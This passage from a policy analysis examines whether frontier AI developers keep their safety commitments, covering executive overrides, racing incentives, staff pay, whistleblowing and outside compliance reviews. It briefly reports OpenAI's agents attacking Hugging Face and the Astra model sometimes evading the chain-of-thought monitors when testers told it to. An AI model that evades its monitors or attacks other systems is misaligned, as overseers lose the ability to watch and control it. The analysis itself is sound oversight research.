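These arrangements now apply to far more consequential decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards before release. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that a new Preparedness Framework was on the way, so the division of power may change too.

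OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1 Astra later that month after its researchers found problems, which suggests that leadership listens to safety staff at least some of the time. But leadership seems to have agreed with the researchers, so the cancellation is weak evidence about how the override would be used if the advisory group opposed a launch that the chief executive wanted.

### Microsoft's test in India

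A safety board with the right to approve releases can still be bypassed by a partner company. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022, before the public had heard of GPT-4, Microsoft tested an early version of it on some Bing users in India without the board's approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. He also said the safety board did nothing to stop a wider launch once it learned what had happened. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

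Keach Hagey's 2025 book on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, adds that nobody had told OpenAI's own directors about the breach. In 2022, one of them learned of it by chance from an employee in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. The joint board was clearly responsible for approving such tests, but the approval process failed because Microsoft had the model and could run it without anyone's permission, and because the people who knew about the breach did not report it to the directors. Staff now have more formal ways to report such things.

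### Should the chief executive be able to overrule safety staff?

The main argument for letting the chief executive decide is accountability. If a committee can block a release, the chief executive can blame it for delays, and its members may never have to answer for the consequences. If one person decides, the board knows whom to dismiss when something goes wrong. Committees can also be slow, and a company whose model has started helping hackers may need to withdraw it or change its safeguards within hours.

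Delaying a release can also make people less safe. A new model may be harder to misuse than the one it replaces, and a committee that gets blamed for disasters but not for delays may hold back an improvement. The committee may also know less about the model than the people who work on it every day.

These are good arguments for letting an executive act alone to stop or repair a model, but much weaker ones for letting an executive release a model over the objections of safety staff. Companies plan major launches weeks ahead and can usually wait a few days for a second opinion. A chief executive can't be held accountable for overruling the staff unless somebody finds out, which may not happen if the staff's advice is confidential. The chief executive is also likely to feel the most pressure to launch when a commitment would be most expensive to keep.

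Spaceflight offers a useful precedent. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its seven crew, the accident investigators recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs. This authority would decide on every waiver of a technical requirement. Programme managers would still run the programme but could no longer grant themselves waivers.

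An AI developer could adopt the same division. The chief executive would choose which models to build and when to launch them, and an independent officer could veto exceptions to the safety framework, but not models that merely seemed like a bad idea. This narrow veto is easier to defend inside a company, and it addresses what outsiders most want to know, whether the company will follow its own rules. But somebody still has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and if the chief executive controls that judgement, the officer may never have an exception to veto.

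A board that can stop a release only by dismissing the chief executive has too blunt a veto. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being candid with it. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back in five days. The dispute was not about a particular release, but it showed that a board's legal authority may count for little when the staff side with the chief executive. Anthropic's Trust relies on a similar power over directors, and would face a similar problem if it tried to use that power against a popular founder.

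It is probably best to require both the chief executive and an independent officer to approve a release, so that either can stop it. If a company keeps an executive override, it should at least send the officer's written objection to the board before the launch and publicly disclose the override afterwards. Chief executives would then have to weigh the embarrassment of overruling their own safety staff against what the company would lose by waiting.

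The rule also has to control the release itself, which the joint safety board's rule failed to do in India. As a security measure, Anthropic planned to require several people to authorise access to model weights. A developer could control launches in the same way, so that its systems will not serve a new frontier model to customers until the independent officer has signed off.

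## Which incentives pull for and against compliance?

Competition is probably the strongest pressure on a developer to break an expensive commitment. A company that holds back a model pays for the delay, and its rivals can use the time to take its customers. So even an officer who can block a launch may approve a model that she would have held back if no rival were close behind.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued that companies may all invest too little in safety even though each would like the whole industry to be careful. To keep the analysis simple, they assumed that each company either invests an acceptable amount in safety or doesn't. Companies that do can still compete on everything else.

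### Two developers who would both rather be careful

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, are each about to release a frontier model. Each can be careful, which means finishing its tests and safeguards first, or it can rush. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for each company, counting profit, reputation and anything else it cares about. Alder's score comes first.

| | Birch is careful | Birch rushes |
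|---|---|---|
| **Alder is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Alder rushes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Birch is careful, Alder does best by being careful too, because it gets 4 instead of 3. Rushing would win it some customers, but Alder cares more about the added danger. If Birch rushes, Alder does best by rushing too, because it gets 2 instead of 0. A careful Alder would lose customers and still face the risks from Birch's model. Birch faces the same choice.

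Alder's decision therefore depends on how likely it thinks Birch is to be careful. If that probability is p, Alder can expect 4p from being careful and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, from rushing. Being careful is better only if 4p is greater than p + 2, so Alder has to be more than two-thirds confident that Birch will be careful. If it thinks the chances are even, it expects 2 from being careful and 2.5 from rushing, so it rushes. If Birch reasons the same way, both companies rush and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by being careful.

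Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust in the other company, and the other four correspond to the four scores Alder might get. Changing any one of these scores by a point in the right direction lowers the confidence Alder needs from two-thirds to a half. For example, if Alder had a longer lead, waiting alone would hurt it less, and its score for that might rise from 0 to 1. If it came to believe that two rushed models would probably cause a disaster, its score for rushing together might fall from 2 to 1. A one-point fine for rushing would lower both of Alder's scores for rushing, so it would need to be only one-third confident.

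Drug companies, like AI developers, gain from being first, but they don't abandon safety to get there. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers have made safety failures expensive enough to deter companies from taking that risk. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI, partly because customers can't easily tell how safe a model is.

In this version of the game, a commitment by one company can change what the other does. If Alder convinces Birch that it will be careful whatever happens, Birch's best reply is to be careful too, and both get 4. A promise that Alder could rewrite overnight would do little to convince Birch, but seeing that Alder has delayed a launch might help a lot. Trust can also erode. If Birch sees Alder skip a test, it may skip one of its own, which gives Alder a reason to skip another.

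In 2018, OpenAI tried to change the incentives by promising that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A rival that believed this would have less to fear from taking its time. But OpenAI would decide which projects deserved its help, so a rival would be unwise to rely on the promise.

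### A rival that races whatever the others do

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, doesn't think AI developers are in this position, or in a prisoner's dilemma, which is the more common comparison. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal, so both would welcome an enforceable agreement. Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the leaders wouldn't welcome one and would take advantage of a rival's pause.

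Suppose Birch is now slightly behind Alder and thinks people exaggerate the dangers. Alder's scores are the same as before, but Birch's have changed.

| | Birch is careful | Birch rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder is careful** | 4, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Alder rushes** | 3, 0 | 2, 3 |

Birch now rushes whatever Alder does, because it gets 5 instead of 2 if Alder is careful, and 3 instead of 0 if Alder rushes. It also prefers both companies rushing to both being careful, since a careful industry would leave Alder in front. That preference makes this different from a prisoner's dilemma. Alder would still like it best if both companies were careful, but it knows Birch will rush, so it rushes too.

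If Alder alone promised to be careful, it would now lose two points and Birch would gain two. Being more open about the promise wouldn't help, because Birch already believes it and plans to exploit it. An outsider should expect Alder to weaken the promise, or find a reason why it doesn't apply, once keeping it becomes a serious disadvantage. Alder would do better to promise to be careful only as long as Birch is. If Birch had its original preferences, this would give Birch a reason to be careful. With Birch's new preferences, the conditional promise wouldn't hurt Alder, but it wouldn't make anyone safer.

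Alder could in theory buy Birch's cooperation. The two companies' scores add up to 6 if both are careful and 5 if both rush, so Alder could pay Birch 1.5 points to be careful and leave both slightly better off than if both had rushed. But someone would have to enforce the deal, because Birch could take the payment and rush anyway. Competition authorities might also object to one developer paying another to slow down. A law that applied to both would avoid these problems.

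Williams and Freund's account of Anthropic's justification for its rewrite is closer to the first table. They call it a collective action problem, in which all the companies could gain by acting together but none wants to go first. They think the problem is real and that Anthropic should therefore campaign harder for regulation. Karnofsky's version makes the case for regulation even stronger, because no voluntary agreement would attract a company that prefers to race.

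Outsiders can't easily tell which table is closer to the truth, especially as Karnofsky doesn't name the companies he has in mind. A leading developer may well face rivals of both kinds, and it has an interest in believing the worst of them because that excuses its own haste. The belief can also be self-fulfilling. If Alder wrongly assumes that Birch will always race, Alder will rush, and Birch will rush in response even if it would otherwise have been careful. Askell and colleagues give a similar warning about treating companies as if they cared only about profit.

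Developers' real choices are also less clear-cut than the tables suggest. A developer can guard well against biological weapons misuse but neglect theft, or skip a precaution without realising it. Being first may also be worth less than companies think, because a later entrant can learn from the leader's mistakes. Askell and colleagues chose to analyse the more pessimistic case, in which the first company gains at least a moderate advantage.

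### What staff gain and lose

The people who carry out a commitment have interests of their own. A product manager with a quarterly revenue target loses out if a launch slips to the next quarter, even if the delay was wise. Promotion decisions can have a similar bias, because a manager can point to a successful launch, but a tester who prevents an accident can't prove it would have happened.

Many staff also own shares. In theory this should make them careful, because a disaster could destroy the company, but they often stand to lose more money from a delay. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of shares and has to advise whether a model needs another month of work on its safeguards. The delay would lower the share price by 5%, costing her $100,000. Releasing the model now would add a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that makes the shares worthless, an expected loss to her of $2,000. If the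 disaster did $100 billion of damage, the smallest economic loss classed as catastrophic in GovAI's rubric, the expected harm to everyone would be $100 million.

Making her hold the shares for longer wouldn't solve this, because their value can't fall below zero. Askell and colleagues note the same problem for whole companies, which may give too little weight to the worst outcomes because they can't pay out more than they have.

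Many AI researchers care about AI's dangers as well as money, and some would resign rather than release a model they thought unsafe. But a company that relies only on its employees' consciences to keep its safety commitments is asking the most careful of them to damage their own careers.

Alaga and colleagues recommend combining rewards with penalties, so that staff follow a framework even when they regard it as a chore. Rewards might include recognition for following it closely, and penalties might include disciplinary action or a loss of pay. But if testers get a bonus whenever a model passes, they have a reason not to look too hard for problems. It would be better to reward them for finishing every test and reporting the results, whatever they are, and to punish people for skipping tests or hiding what they found. Aviation offers a precedent for rewarding disclosure, since American pilots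 who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a developer's pay rules work this way, because companies usually keep the details of staff bonuses private. Karnofsky has partly described Anthropic's incentives. He expects that if staff missed a goal in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company would be embarrassed, its leaders would be annoyed, and performance reviews would reflect the failure. That would link careers, and perhaps pay, to safety work. But this is his expectation, not a published rule, and the Roadmap's goals are separate from the commitments in the policy.

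Microsoft went further on ordinary cybersecurity in May 2024, after state-backed hackers had broken into its systems. It announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress with its security plans. An AI developer could do the same for its safety framework. US public companies generally have to explain how they set their top executives' pay, so Anthropic's first pay disclosures since its stock market listing in November 2026 may show whether it does this.

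### The pressure not to declare a threshold crossed

Penalties can also distort judgement when they fall on the company instead of its staff. Under Anthropic's old policy, crossing one of the higher capability thresholds would have required safeguards that the company did not expect to have ready. Declaring the threshold crossed would therefore have meant pausing the company's main work. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic cited this incentive not to declare a crossing as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy.

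Karnofsky says that while he worked on the policy, he felt strong pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, though he was close to those decisions.

Incentives can influence whether a developer concludes that a model has crossed a danger threshold, even if nobody lies. Staff choose which tests to run, how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities, and how to interpret borderline results. Suppose a model passes seven out of ten tests for a dangerous ability. The team will probably declare the threshold crossed if that means writing an extra chapter of a report, but if it means stopping training for two years, someone will argue that the three failed tests were the most realistic ones, and someone else will propose another test.

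Karnofsky's solution was to remove the automatic pause. Anthropic's Risk Reports now have to describe whatever danger there is, but reporting it doesn't automatically stop the company's work. He thinks this makes it easier to be honest.

The main objection is that removing the consequence removes much of the pressure to prepare. A developer that will have to stop training without better security has a strong reason to start building it early. If it only has to publish a report admitting that its security is inadequate, it can put the work off. Williams and Freund add that releasing a model in breach of a pause commitment would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. They don't expect the same reaction when a developer reports that the risk is unacceptable and then justifies going ahead. They were less worried about losing the commitment than some others, partly because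 they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

Karnofsky acknowledges that people at Anthropic have debated whether the Roadmap will push them as hard as the old policy did, but he is fairly optimistic. In his experience, staff worked on a goal because everyone knew the company had publicly adopted it and its leaders supported it, and the threat of a pause never made them drop everything else.

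Anthropic's progress against jailbreaks is his best example, but it is inconclusive because the company made much of that progress while the pause commitment was still in force. The goal the company met in October 2026, to build its own method of finding jailbreaks, is better evidence that a public target can work without a threat behind it. But that goal took far fewer resources than protecting model weights from a state would, so we can infer little from it about whether a company would make larger sacrifices for a target it could miss without breaking a promise.

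Changing the rules can also change which claims a developer has an incentive to make. Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic had kept its pause commitment and relied on the exception for dangerous rivals, it would have had a reason to argue that its own model added little risk. Under the current policy, staff who want to avoid a vote by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have a mild incentive to say that this kind of argument played only a minor role.

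A more promising approach is to make the first consequences smaller and apply them earlier. A company might restrict access to a model and add monitoring as soon as it can't rule out that the model has crossed a threshold, and stop training only if later evidence is more worrying. Staff would then have less reason to avoid reporting warning signs, and the company would still have a reason to prepare. It would also help if the person who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold had no bonus or launch date at stake.

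### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Companies sometimes stick to a principle even when it is expensive. In February 2026, the American defence department insisted that its AI suppliers permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to allow the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, though it did not object to military work in general. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) notes that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks.

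Amodei announced the refusal on 26 February, knowing that officials had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and they did so the next day. President Trump told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that military contractors and the firms working with them must stop doing business with the company, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reported that the label endangered a $200 million contract. Losing the contractors as customers could have cost far more, because many large companies sell something to the Pentagon.

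Courts have limited some of the damage. In August, a judge in California ruled the designation unlawful. She observed that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). But in September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. That decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse wrote in late November that the court probably would.

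This is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up money and political favour to stand by something they have said publicly. It is weaker evidence that they would pause a model, because the disputed restrictions limited how the government could use Claude and were not part of the company's safety framework. Those restrictions mainly threatened Anthropic's sales. Its pause commitment might have let rivals overtake it, and Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February, two days before it refused the Pentagon's terms.

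Anthropic's reasoning could explain the difference. It argued that falling behind would leave it unable to do safety research. Losing a defence contract threatens that research much less. If its leaders think this way, a forecaster should expect them to be firmest about commitments that cost revenue and least firm about those that would make the company fall behind.

The dispute also shows that a government can push against restrictions as well as for them. The judges who sided with the Pentagon accepted its fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised military work. Other developers now have a reason to avoid similar promises, or to make them quietly.

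### OpenAI's delays to Astra

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra is a closer test of an if-then commitment. The company's Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards, during development and before release, for a model at the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI did slow down, but the order of events in the summer of 2026 is easy to get wrong.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July | Paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
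| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

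Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the August announcement as a pause in Astra's development, and suggested it might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. But OpenAI wrote that day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it had paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new controls.

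The two-week halt was a separate measure that covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI later said it ordered this halt after the Hugging Face attack to make its training systems more secure. It reported no new halt after formally rating the model Critical, and customers had the model two days later. OpenAI believed its safeguards were ready when it gave that rating, so declaring that the model had crossed the threshold no longer meant a long wait.

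OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates that the company's new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Unlike the delay from a two-week pause, this extra computing continues for as long as the monitoring does. OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra whenever the model uses tools, and limited who could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

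OpenAI's conduct over Astra is some of the best evidence so far that a framework can slow a leading developer down, but this evidence has fairly clear limits. OpenAI had other reasons to improve its security, since its own agents had just attacked another company. It didn't publish how much it spent, and outsiders can't work out how long the delay was because it didn't publish Astra's original launch date either. OpenAI also decided itself when the safeguards were good enough, less than four weeks after it first raised the alarm.

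OpenAI's decision to release Astra was debatable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers instructed the model to evade these monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because other tests had found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. A more cautious company might have waited until it understood the problem better. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a finding that made its decision look worse.

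The delays are also relevant to Karnofsky's worry about rivals. OpenAI held back work in August, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November, without any binding agreement between them. At least for a few weeks, neither behaved like a company that races no matter what the others do. A delay of several months would be a much harder test.

### Reputation, recruits and customers

A public promise gives a company a reason to comply, because breaking it would be embarrassing. Karnofsky saw this affect everyday decisions at Anthropic after the company published its report on the ASL-3 safeguards. When staff considered weakening a safeguard or exempting a customer, someone would often point out that they would have to explain it in the next version of the report. This pressure can work even without close outside scrutiny, as long as staff expect to publish an explanation.

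Companies with the best reputations may have the most to lose. In a 2006 study of US car recalls, Mooweon Rhee and Pamela Haunschild found that carmakers with good reputations suffered more in the market after a recall than those with poor ones. A developer that sells itself as the safe choice should therefore have a stronger reason to keep its promises. It also has a stronger reason to promise less, or to word its promises so loosely that nobody can show it broke them. According to Williams and Freund, some people lost trust in Anthropic when it dropped the pause commitment, because it had let them believe the promise was more binding than it was.

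Skilled researchers are scarce, and some care a great deal about how their employer behaves, so a developer that neglects its promises can lose them to a direct competitor. Jan Leike, whose team at OpenAI had run short of computing power, joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning. Some critics of Anthropic's rewrite also said that people had made career decisions because of the pause commitment, though Karnofsky had seen few specific examples. Recruitment can also discourage compliance, since many researchers want to work on the most capable models and may avoid a company that has fallen behind.

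Customers give developers good reasons to keep commitments that protect customers, but less reason to keep those that protect everyone else. A bank that uses an AI agent wants it to follow instructions and tell the truth about what it has done, so a developer that fixes deceptive behaviour can expect to sell more. The same bank gains almost nothing from safeguards that stop a stranger from using the model to make a pathogen, so it has less reason to pay for them. Askell and colleagues compare this to a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the people who bought it.

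Customers may even object to safeguards that protect other people. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and said it planned to reduce these interruptions over time. Some of these changes will sensibly correct false alarms. But frustrated customers complain, while the people the safeguards protect usually don't know about them, so OpenAI will face much more pressure to loosen the safeguards than to keep them strict.

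## How would anyone know that a commitment was being broken?

If a developer quietly loosened a safeguard it had promised to keep strict, its own staff would probably notice first. An outside reviewer might find out months later, if the company provided the right records. Everyone else would have to work it out from what the company published.

### Monitoring inside the company

To monitor whether its staff are following the framework, a company usually has to turn vague promises into targets. For example, it might replace a promise to respond "quickly" to new jailbreaks with a target of fixing nine in ten of them within a week, which a manager can check.

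Targets suit work that happens often. Some commitments, such as cutting off access after someone steals model weights, apply only in emergencies that may never happen, so a company has to test them with drills. It could stage a false alarm at night and time how long the engineer on duty takes to reach someone with the authority to act. If the staff know about the drill beforehand, it will show whether they can follow the procedure, but not whether they would remember it in a real emergency.

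Good records help a company find the failures that its targets and drills miss. Anthropic could trace its misconfigured cyber tests because it had kept hundreds of millions of records. But those records had existed for months before anyone searched them for this problem. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets a more ambitious goal, which it calls "eyes on everything". The company plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from its published principles for Claude. Such a system could also catch broken safety commitments if Anthropic set it up to look for them. It would probably be better at catching a careless engineer than an executive who had decided to ignore a rule, since executives would decide what happened to its warnings.

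Records can also help investigators years later. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to keep documents on their evaluations, safeguards and main risk decisions for at least ten years, and to show them to the EU's AI Office on request.

Employees can also monitor whether a company keeps its commitments, if they have enough information. In April 2026, Anthropic promised to share complete Risk Reports with all staff with regular security clearance. By July, it was promising the complete version to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest. The change makes leaks less likely, but fewer people may be able to spot a false statement. For its report on the model Mythos Preview, Anthropic showed the redacted passages to technical employees and an internal "Stress-Testing Team". It also planned to ask reviewers inside and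 outside the company whether the redactions were appropriate.

### What Anthropic has reported about itself

Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under the policy is still a useful example of a developer checking itself. Anthropic admitted four small lapses and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better process for tracking compliance.

All four lapses concerned how or when Anthropic tested its models, and none involved security, staffing or a decision to release a model. Anthropic may have had no lapses in those areas, or they may have gone unnoticed, since a late test is much easier to notice than a security team that is slightly too small. An internal report had disclosed at least one of the lapses, the lack of basic elicitation techniques in some tests, before the public heard of it.

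Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has made this kind of reporting routine. Each Risk Report should list any Roadmap goals the company missed and describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed, even temporarily, from those in the previous report. Readers can compare one report with the next, but Anthropic decides which differences are noteworthy. The rule is also quite lenient, because the company can depart from the safeguards it has described and still comply, provided it reports the change. Anthropic does say it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

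### Staff who report a breach

An employee who sees a breach needs someone to tell and some assurance that she won't lose her job for reporting it. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute scored companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items in five groups. The table shows the averages for the five companies that scored at least 1 overall.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
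|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection for people who report | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Rules specific to AI safety | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba Cloud and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0. The institute gave no points where it had no information, so a low score may reflect secrecy as well as a poor policy. Google does not publish a full whistleblowing policy for its AI staff, and its high score is based largely on what it told the institute privately.

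The companies did worst on checking whether their systems for handling reports work. None got any points for measuring results, such as how long investigations take or how many people suffer retaliation. None promised to watch for retaliation for a year after an investigation ended, though a manager who wanted to punish someone might well wait a few months. OpenAI got full marks for promising to acknowledge a report within a week and give the person who made it feedback within three months, while Anthropic got no points for either.

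Anthropic's reporting system is otherwise fairly strong. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously and choose a recipient who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The board hears about reports every quarter, including those the company could not substantiate. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the board hears promptly, and Anthropic may then tell the public but doesn't have to. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) points out that the published procedure covers only breaches of the safety policy, while other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not made public.

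Former employees can often speak more freely, unless they have signed a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids them to criticise the company. In 2024, OpenAI drew heavy criticism because under its exit agreements, people who refused to sign such a promise or later broke it could lose their shares. It told the institute in 2026 that it now uses non-disparagement clauses only when both sides agree not to criticise each other. That exception could matter a great deal if a departing head of safety signs a mutual agreement. OpenAI's confidentiality clauses can still limit what people say publicly, but not what they tell a regulator.

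Anthropic has promised that any non-disparagement clause it offers will let people raise safety concerns and reveal that the clause exists. Being able to reveal the clause is useful because outsiders often can't tell whether a former employee has nothing to say or isn't allowed to speak. Meta got no points for exempting safety concerns from such agreements, and it has enforced one against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. An arbitrator barred her from promoting the book, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her case is not about a safety framework, but Meta's AI staff probably know about it.

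The law has added some protection for whistleblowers since 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Because the act requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, reporting a broken commitment can count as reporting a violation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on the investigation. Illinois has passed similar protections in SB 315.

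But California defines a covered employee narrowly, as someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer or contractor who sees that the company skipped a test might have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

### How an outside compliance review works

A company could also invite an independent organisation to check whether it is following its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a review could work. It distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company implements it are good enough to control the risks.

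Suppose a developer has promised to keep a model's safety case up to date after release. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough to use. The first step is to turn the promise into an objective, an outcome that must hold if the developer is keeping its word. Here the objective is that the safety case stays accurate after release.

The next step is to list controls, which are the things people must do to achieve the objective. The company, or a firm it hires, identifies the controls already in place and adds any that are missing before the review starts. The reviewer then tests a random selection and marks each one yes or no. The table shows the five controls that Homewood and colleagues suggest for this objective, with invented evidence and findings.

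| Control | Evidence the reviewer checks | In place? |
|---|---|---|
| Two named people monitor the safety case | Interviews with both, and notes of their work | Yes |
| The engineer on call has a procedure for escalating incidents | A surprise drill | Yes |
| Product managers sort and pass on users' reports | Twenty reports chosen at random, six of which went no further than an inbox | No |
| Staff review the ways someone could misuse the model every quarter | Dated minutes, with one quarter missing | No |
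| The team discusses the safety case after each release | Minutes compared with the list of releases | Yes |

A score of three out of five would summarize these findings poorly. The two failures make each other worse, because users may have reported a new kind of misuse in a quarter when nobody was reviewing the possibilities. The reviewer should therefore describe the failures as well as count them. Even if the developer passed on all five controls, its safety case could still be weak, and only an adequacy review would reveal that.

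The result depends heavily on what the reviewer can see. Homewood and colleagues sort evidence into four tiers. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, could confirm that the company had appointed two monitors, but not that they had done anything. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, would show some of their work. For operational evidence, the reviewer interviews staff and watches them work. Technical evidence includes system logs and the reviewer's own tests. The later tiers are more convincing, but they expose more secrets and take up more of the company's time.

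A developer might reasonably worry that reviewers will leak sensitive information. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping sensitive files in a supervised room and logging what each reviewer reads. Staff may also hide problems, out of loyalty or because they fear that a written admission could be used against the company in court. Some will behave better when they know a review is coming, so the company can schedule it just before a major release, when careful behaviour matters most.

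A more basic weakness is that the company can help write its own checklist. It could choose controls it already passes, or interpret a vague commitment in the way that is easiest to meet. Reviewers should therefore compare the controls with the commitment's original wording, and say publicly when a commitment is too vague to check.

Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either of the two less demanding reviews they outline. In the simplest, an accounting firm looks at high-level documents, and the company announces only that a review took place. This might help the board, but outsiders would learn almost nothing. In the more ambitious version, an accounting firm works with an AI evaluation firm every year and interviews staff. The company publishes the overall result and, if it fails in a few key areas, delays certain releases or other steps. That would be far more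 useful to a forecaster, and the extra cost seems small for companies of this size.

### Anthropic's annual review

Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its policy's main procedural commitments. The review doesn't cover "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could check, for example, that the board received a Risk Report, but wouldn't judge whether the report's conclusions were right.

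Homewood and colleagues listed this promise in 2025, along with a similar one from the Emirati company G42, so Anthropic should have completed at least one review by now. There seems to be no published result. Anthropic hasn't promised to publish one, so not publishing doesn't break the policy, but outsiders can't tell whether the review happened, who did it or what they found.

Anthropic has much stricter rules for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company or depend entirely on work from AI developers. They see nearly everything, and Anthropic asks them to publish their findings, including any criticism of how it treated them. The policy requires such a review when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. But a review requested by the Long-Term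 Benefit Trust may be private.

Anthropic could apply the same rules on independence and publication to its annual compliance review. Even a one-page statement of who did the review, which commitments it covered and how many the company had broken would be a large improvement.

### Who pays the auditor?

Publication won't help much if the reviewer is afraid to criticise the client. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors want to keep large clients, and that an audit firm may be even more lenient if it also sells the client other services. This could be a serious problem in AI, where only a handful of developers would buy these reviews and losing one of them could ruin a small specialist firm.

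Developers already have this kind of relationship with the firms that test their models. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it pays outside testers regardless of what they conclude. OpenAI listed METR and the American and British government institutes as testers with no financial ties to it, but did not include Irregular, Apollo Research or SecureBio. Both companies have final control over how their own reports describe the outside tests. A fee that doesn't depend on the result is a sensible safeguard, but the company still chooses whom to hire next time.

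The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013. Gujarat required certain factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

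The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group carried on as before. In the other, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a common fund instead of letting the factories pay them.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

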